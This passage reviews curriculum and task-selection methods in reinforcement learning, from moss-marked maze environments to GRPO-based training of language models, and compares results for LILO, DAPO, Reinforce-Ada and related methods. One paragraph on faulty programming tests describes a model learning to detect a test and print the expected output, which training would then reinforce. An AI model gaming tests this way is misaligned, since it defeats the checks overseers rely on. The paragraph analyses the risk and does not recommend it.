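| Training method | New mazes | Unusual mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of the 512 mazes | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| PLR on the 512 mazes | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Domain randomization | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| PLR⊥ | 29% | 19% | 2% |
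| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| ACCEL, starting from the 512 mazes | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| DRED with ACCEL's edits | 89% | 80% | 34% |
| DRED with the generative model | 95% | 87% | 46% |

Keeping the original mazes prominent early in training seems to matter more than the generative model. ACCEL starting from the 512 mazes and DRED with ACCEL's edits differ only in how soon the edited mazes enter training. DRED, which introduces them gradually, solved a share of the new mazes that was 32 percentage points higher. Replacing the edits with the generative model added another 6 points.

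Comparing returns on the training and test sets, the usual check for overfitting, does not detect the drift. ACCEL's agents did equally badly on the 512 original mazes and on the test mazes, so the difference was about zero. Garcin and colleagues instead compare the return on the levels the teacher selects with the return on the original mazes. This difference was 0.66 for ACCEL, on a scale from 0 to 1, and zero for DRED with the generative model. ACCEL's agents had learned to solve the mazes that ACCEL showed them, in which moss was a poor predictor of where the goal was. Unlike the mouse in the corner, they pursued the right goal but had learned the wrong way to search for it.

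The comparison puts domain randomization, PLR⊥ and ordinary ACCEL at a disadvantage, because they never received the 512 mazes and had no other information showing that moss mattered. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, study a related problem in curricula made of simpler versions of a target task. When unobserved factors influence the environment, the best decisions in a simpler task may not be the best ones in the target task. Their algorithm selects tasks whose best decisions do carry over, but it also needs outside information, namely qualitative knowledge about causes and effects in the target task.

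Moss in these mazes, like the corner in the mouse's maze, usually indicates where the reward is. Garcin and colleagues want the agent to rely on the moss, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues want the mouse to stop relying on the corner. Regret can't be used to decide which patterns to keep, because it is computed as if the agent should handle every level the simulator can produce. A designer who expects moss to mark the goal in the real world has to add that information to training through example levels, as in DRED, or known frequencies, as in SAMPLR.

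## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement?

A large language model can also learn by trial and error if a program can check its work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model responds to a question, such as a math problem, and a program compares the response with an answer key. The model earns a reward of 1 if the response matches and usually 0 if it doesn't. Each question corresponds to a level, and writing one response is an episode.

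The same problem arises, since the model learns nothing from questions it always or never answers correctly. But the remedies have to differ somewhat, because a training set contains thousands of questions rather than a practically unlimited supply of mazes, and a single answer can run to thousands of words.

### Groups of answers with equal rewards

Most researchers in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but has no value network. The model writes a group of $n$ answers to each question, and GRPO compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

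$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these "silent groups".

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, independently each time. All $n$ answers are correct with probability $p^n$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a mixed group is

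$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For $n = 2$ this is $2p(1-p)$, or twice the learnability. With eight answers, the chance is 99% at a success rate of 50% but only 8% at a success rate of 1%. With 64 answers, the 8% rises to 47%. The formula is symmetric, so a question that the model gets right 99% of the time is just as likely to produce a group whose answers all get the same reward as one it gets right 1% of the time.

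When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO favors questions of middling difficulty less strongly than learnability does, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all the rewards are equal. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, calculate that the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the group's success rate matches the true rate, $p$. At a success rate of 10%, this average is 60% of its maximum, while learnability is 36% of its maximum.

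Groups with zero advantages can still change the model, because many implementations also penalize it for drifting from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this with 190 math questions that a small model had answered correctly either every time or never in 512 attempts. During training on these questions alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model near its starting point.

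### Learnability sampling for language models

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, adapted learnability sampling from environment design. At each training step, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate questions, usually four times as many as the batch needs.
2. Let the model answer each candidate eight times, and compute $p(1-p)$ from the results.
3. Train on the questions with the highest scores.

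They also prove that, under certain assumptions, learnability limits how much a small gradient step can improve the policy. The result covers PPO and similar algorithms, but not GRPO's normalized advantages.

The experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. VinePPO, one of the algorithms tested, replaces PPO's value network with estimates from many extra answers. The speedup in the table compares the number of training steps each method needed to match ordinary training's best test accuracy.

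| Algorithm | Training questions | Speedup in steps | Final accuracy, ordinary | Final accuracy, LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 times | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (grade school problems) | 1.9 times | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed sources) | 1.5 times | 35.5% | 37.1% |

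The threefold speedup that Foster and colleagues emphasize occurs only with VinePPO. LILO's extra answers also take time to generate. A PPO step took 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without it, so PPO's 2.5-fold speedup is closer to twofold when measured in time. VinePPO already generates so many answers that LILO raised its step time only from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds. The final gains are 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. They have no error bars because repeated runs were too expensive, but all five comparisons favor LILO.

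Sampling for Learnability refills its buffer of levels only every 50 or 100 updates, but this did not carry over to language models. When Foster and colleagues did something similar, the model overfitted to the stored questions, even when they refreshed the buffer every five steps. Choosing new questions at every step solved the problem. GSM8K has only about 8,000 questions, whereas a maze generator can always supply new mazes.

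Better selection of training questions did not improve generalization to test questions. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and the relation between the two was about the same with and without LILO. Selection also gave little benefit to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, although many of its training questions still had high learnability.

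### What it costs to find useful questions

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that filters questions after the model has answered them. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full. In the published settings, a batch has 512 questions with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers. If 40% of groups were mixed, the model would need to write about 20,480 answers to fill the batch.

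Adding this filter to four other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the changes, though only two or three of the competition's 30 problems. *DAPO* argues that the filter need not slow training, because the longest answers determine how long a batch takes when many are written in parallel.

In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose questions from records of earlier attempts and reported 57% less time overhead per training step than with DAPO's filter. They average each question's results over time because success rates from a single step fluctuate widely. They also criticize the rule used for the language model Kimi k1.5, which favors questions in proportion to their failure rate. This rule selects many questions that the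 model never solves. Selecting by failure rate similarly did poorly in robot navigation when unsolvable levels were allowed.

Choosing whole categories of questions takes less compute. Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), by Chen and colleagues, scores each category, such as a difficulty level, by a running average of the absolute advantage of recent answers. GRPO already computes these advantages, so SEC needs no extra answers. SEC samples higher-scoring categories more often but picks questions at random within them, so it cannot avoid impossible questions in an otherwise useful category.

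Chen and colleagues trained models on three kinds of puzzle and tested them on harder versions. With a model of 3 billion weights, SEC beat random order on all three, for example by 54% to 48% on a number puzzle. With 7 billion weights, SEC did better on only one, and random order was 1 or 2 points ahead on the others. The largest relative gain they report, 33% on AIME 2024, is a rise from 7.5% to 10%, which amounts to less than one additional problem solved.

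The reward for these puzzles also lets unsolved questions score highly. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if it is in the correct format and 0 if it isn't. If half the answers in a group are wrong but well formatted and the rest are badly formatted, GRPO's normalization gives advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were correct. SEC could then favor a category in which the model is learning only the format.

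Methods that predict which individual questions will be useful try to avoid both the wasted answers and the coarse categories. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) cluster questions by how the model represents them internally. Their Bayesian Manifold Curriculum (BMC) estimates the learning signal of each question and uses each result to update the estimates for similar questions. Adaptive selection raised the share of mixed groups by roughly 40% relative to uniform sampling. Training took about as long as with uniform sampling, and the times were closer for the larger of two models.

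BMC needs data for its estimates, however, so in these experiments the model first worked through every training question once, which took 136 steps. *ThinkPrior* points out that this early computation counts toward the training budget, and proposes estimating difficulty before the model has answered any questions. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects questions without generating extra answers, but deliberately includes some whose usefulness is still uncertain.

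Some methods instead divide a fixed number of answers unevenly among questions. The method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with a few answers to every question in the batch, then repeatedly adds more for the questions whose rewards vary most. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses a small pilot sample to decide which questions get the remaining answers. It recommends keeping questions that the model rarely solves, since they may soon become more useful, and dropping those the model has nearly mastered.

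### Too hard, or too few attempts?

A small pilot sample can miss the hard questions it is meant to find. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that four attempts will all fail. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to two-stage methods in *Reinforce-Ada*, and argue more broadly that silent groups are often "a statistical artifact of undersampling".

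Their evidence comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Before training, it solved 26.5% of a set of math problems on the first attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. After some training, it solved 35.3% of the problems four times out of four, but only 10.2% of them 256 times out of 256. Most of the groups whose answers were all right or all wrong would therefore have included both right and wrong answers if the groups had been large enough.

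The missing signal may still have been small. At a success rate of 1%, learnability is about 0.01 however many answers the model writes. More attempts give a better estimate of the gradient but do not make the expected gradient larger. Some of the successes in 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses, since the checker tests only the final result.

Xiong and colleagues respond by changing the objective. Instead of the average success rate, they maximize the average of $\log p$, so that an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. This divides the gradient for each question by $p$. In the notation of the earlier derivation for a single level, the expected gradient becomes

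$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p}\,(\bar z_{+} - \bar z_{-}) = (1-p)\,(\bar z_{+} - \bar z_{-})$$

The weight is now the failure rate, so the hardest questions get the most weight. But a question's gradient can be estimated only if the model answers it correctly at least once, which takes many attempts when the question is hard.

In the most successful version of Reinforce-Ada, the model keeps answering a question until it has enough correct and enough incorrect answers, or has given 32 answers in total. It then trains on four of them, two of each kind if possible. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average test score of 47.6%. Ordinary GRPO scored 45.3% with four answers per question and 47.3% with 16, and DAPO scored 45.9%.

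A training step took 290 seconds with this version, compared with 102 for GRPO with four answers. Xiong and colleagues report convergence up to twice as fast, but their learning curves show progress per step, so on this model the method may well have been slower in real time. On a model with 7 billion weights, each step took only 59% longer, because updating the larger model takes up a larger share of the time.

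They also tested whether filtering harms performance on particular kinds of question. They took 5,000 training questions from a set chosen to be hard, sorted them by the untrained model's success rate over 16 attempts, and measured accuracy on them after training.

| Success rate before training | Questions | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
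| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 870 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Over 50% | 63 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

The first row supports the argument about undersampling. The model had failed each of these questions 16 times in a row, yet after training with any of the methods, it solved more than a third of them. DAPO did slightly better than GRPO on the hardest questions, so its filter does not seem to have kept the model from learning to solve them.

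DAPO's accuracy on the easiest questions fell by 5.7 points, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to its discarding questions that the model usually solves. The evidence is thin, because only 63 questions were in the easiest group. The starting accuracy of 61.5% is also probably too high. The model had earlier solved each of these questions only once or twice in 16 attempts, so some probably reached the top row of success rates by luck. The comparison with GRPO avoids that bias, and DAPO scored 13 points lower. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, as it was for the walkers that stopped practicing on easy tracks.

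The main training set also limits what the study can show about impossible questions, because Xiong and colleagues had already removed every question that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts. This filter removes impossible questions, but also 44% of those with a 5% success rate. Their finding that more attempts recover the signal therefore applies to questions already known to be solvable.

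### Productive questions and useful ones

A question can provide a strong learning signal without teaching the skills that matter later. McKenzie and colleagues compared five ways of choosing training questions and found that none was best on every test. One of them, BMC, did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but did worse than some alternatives on several of the English math tests that most resembled its training data.

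They suggest that BMC spent effort on kinds of question that these tests hardly measure, and call this an "evaluation deadzone". The explanation is plausible, but it could excuse any disappointing result unless researchers can find a test that shows the missing skills.

Filtering can also accidentally change the mix of questions, so that a batch no longer reflects the training set. DAPO's implementation keeps mixed groups in the order they arrive and drops any left over once the batch is full. McKenzie and colleagues think this removed a disproportionate share of the rarer kinds of question. That explanation fits DAPO's poor results on Chinese math tests.

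The proposed remedy gives the teacher examples of the target task. A version of BMC favors training questions that the model represents similarly to these examples, without training on the examples. This version changed which tests the model did well on while keeping about the same amount of learning signal. As with the moss mazes, the information about what matters had to come from something other than the success rates. If the examples come from a test, that test no longer measures performance independently.

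### Wrong answer keys and impossible tests

A question with a wrong answer key can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. If it never does, every answer earns zero and the question just wastes computation, as a sealed maze does. If one answer in eight makes the same mistake as the key, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

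Sampling more answers to find rare successes makes this worse. If 2% of the model's answers match a wrong key, a group of four contains a match 8% of the time, but a group of 32 contains one 48% of the time. Reinforce-Ada would then include the match among the four answers it trains on. Filtering out questions the model never solves removes many harmless errors in the key but keeps the ones the model has started to match.

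Programming tasks carry a similar risk. If a test contradicts the instructions, no honest solution can pass it, but a program might pass by detecting the test and printing the expected output. Once the model finds this trick, some attempts in a group pass while others fail, and training makes the trick more likely. The task's learnability score would rise until the trick worked about half the time. This is an inference from how the scores are calculated. None of the experiments above trained a model on deliberately faulty tasks, so they do not show how quickly models learn to game them.

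*DAPO* provides evidence that incorrect rewards can slow training. The system originally penalized answers that exceeded the length limit, even when the reasoning so far was sound. Ignoring those answers during training raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. The system also rewrites questions so that every answer is a whole number, because a program can misread more complicated expressions. Xiong and colleagues run the checker on the reference solutions and discard any question whose solution fails. This catches faults in the checker or the formatting, but it may miss a reference solution that is consistently wrong.

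Some questions are faulty in a way that no answer key can fix. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin someone has just flipped shows heads or tails. Like a level decided by chance, this question gets the highest possible learnability score.

### Checking environments for agents

Developers increasingly train language models as agents that take many actions in a simulated environment. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) say that designers typically check whether each environment runs and gives a reliable reward. These checks catch broken tasks, but a working environment can still be far too hard for the agent.

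Researchers collected 200 environments that show the agent images as well as text. With total computation fixed, adding more types of environment did not steadily improve the agent and sometimes made it worse. The average score of one model trained on a mixture was 10.7% lower than that of separate models. When the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions for the same tasks, the drop was only 1.3%. Gradients were also more strongly opposed in the image versions, which suggests that interference contributed to the drop.

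Zhu and colleagues therefore selected 30 environments that together cover the skills needed in all 200, avoiding close duplicates and pairs with conflicting gradients. Agents trained on these 30 could outperform those trained on all 200.

To make hard environments learnable, the curriculum first gives the agent extra help in words. A text description of the current state raised the average score on single-turn tasks from 13.5% to 31.7%, before any further training. The curriculum then withdraws this help in stages, moving from small to larger versions of a task within each stage, and keeps mixing in earlier stages to reduce forgetting.
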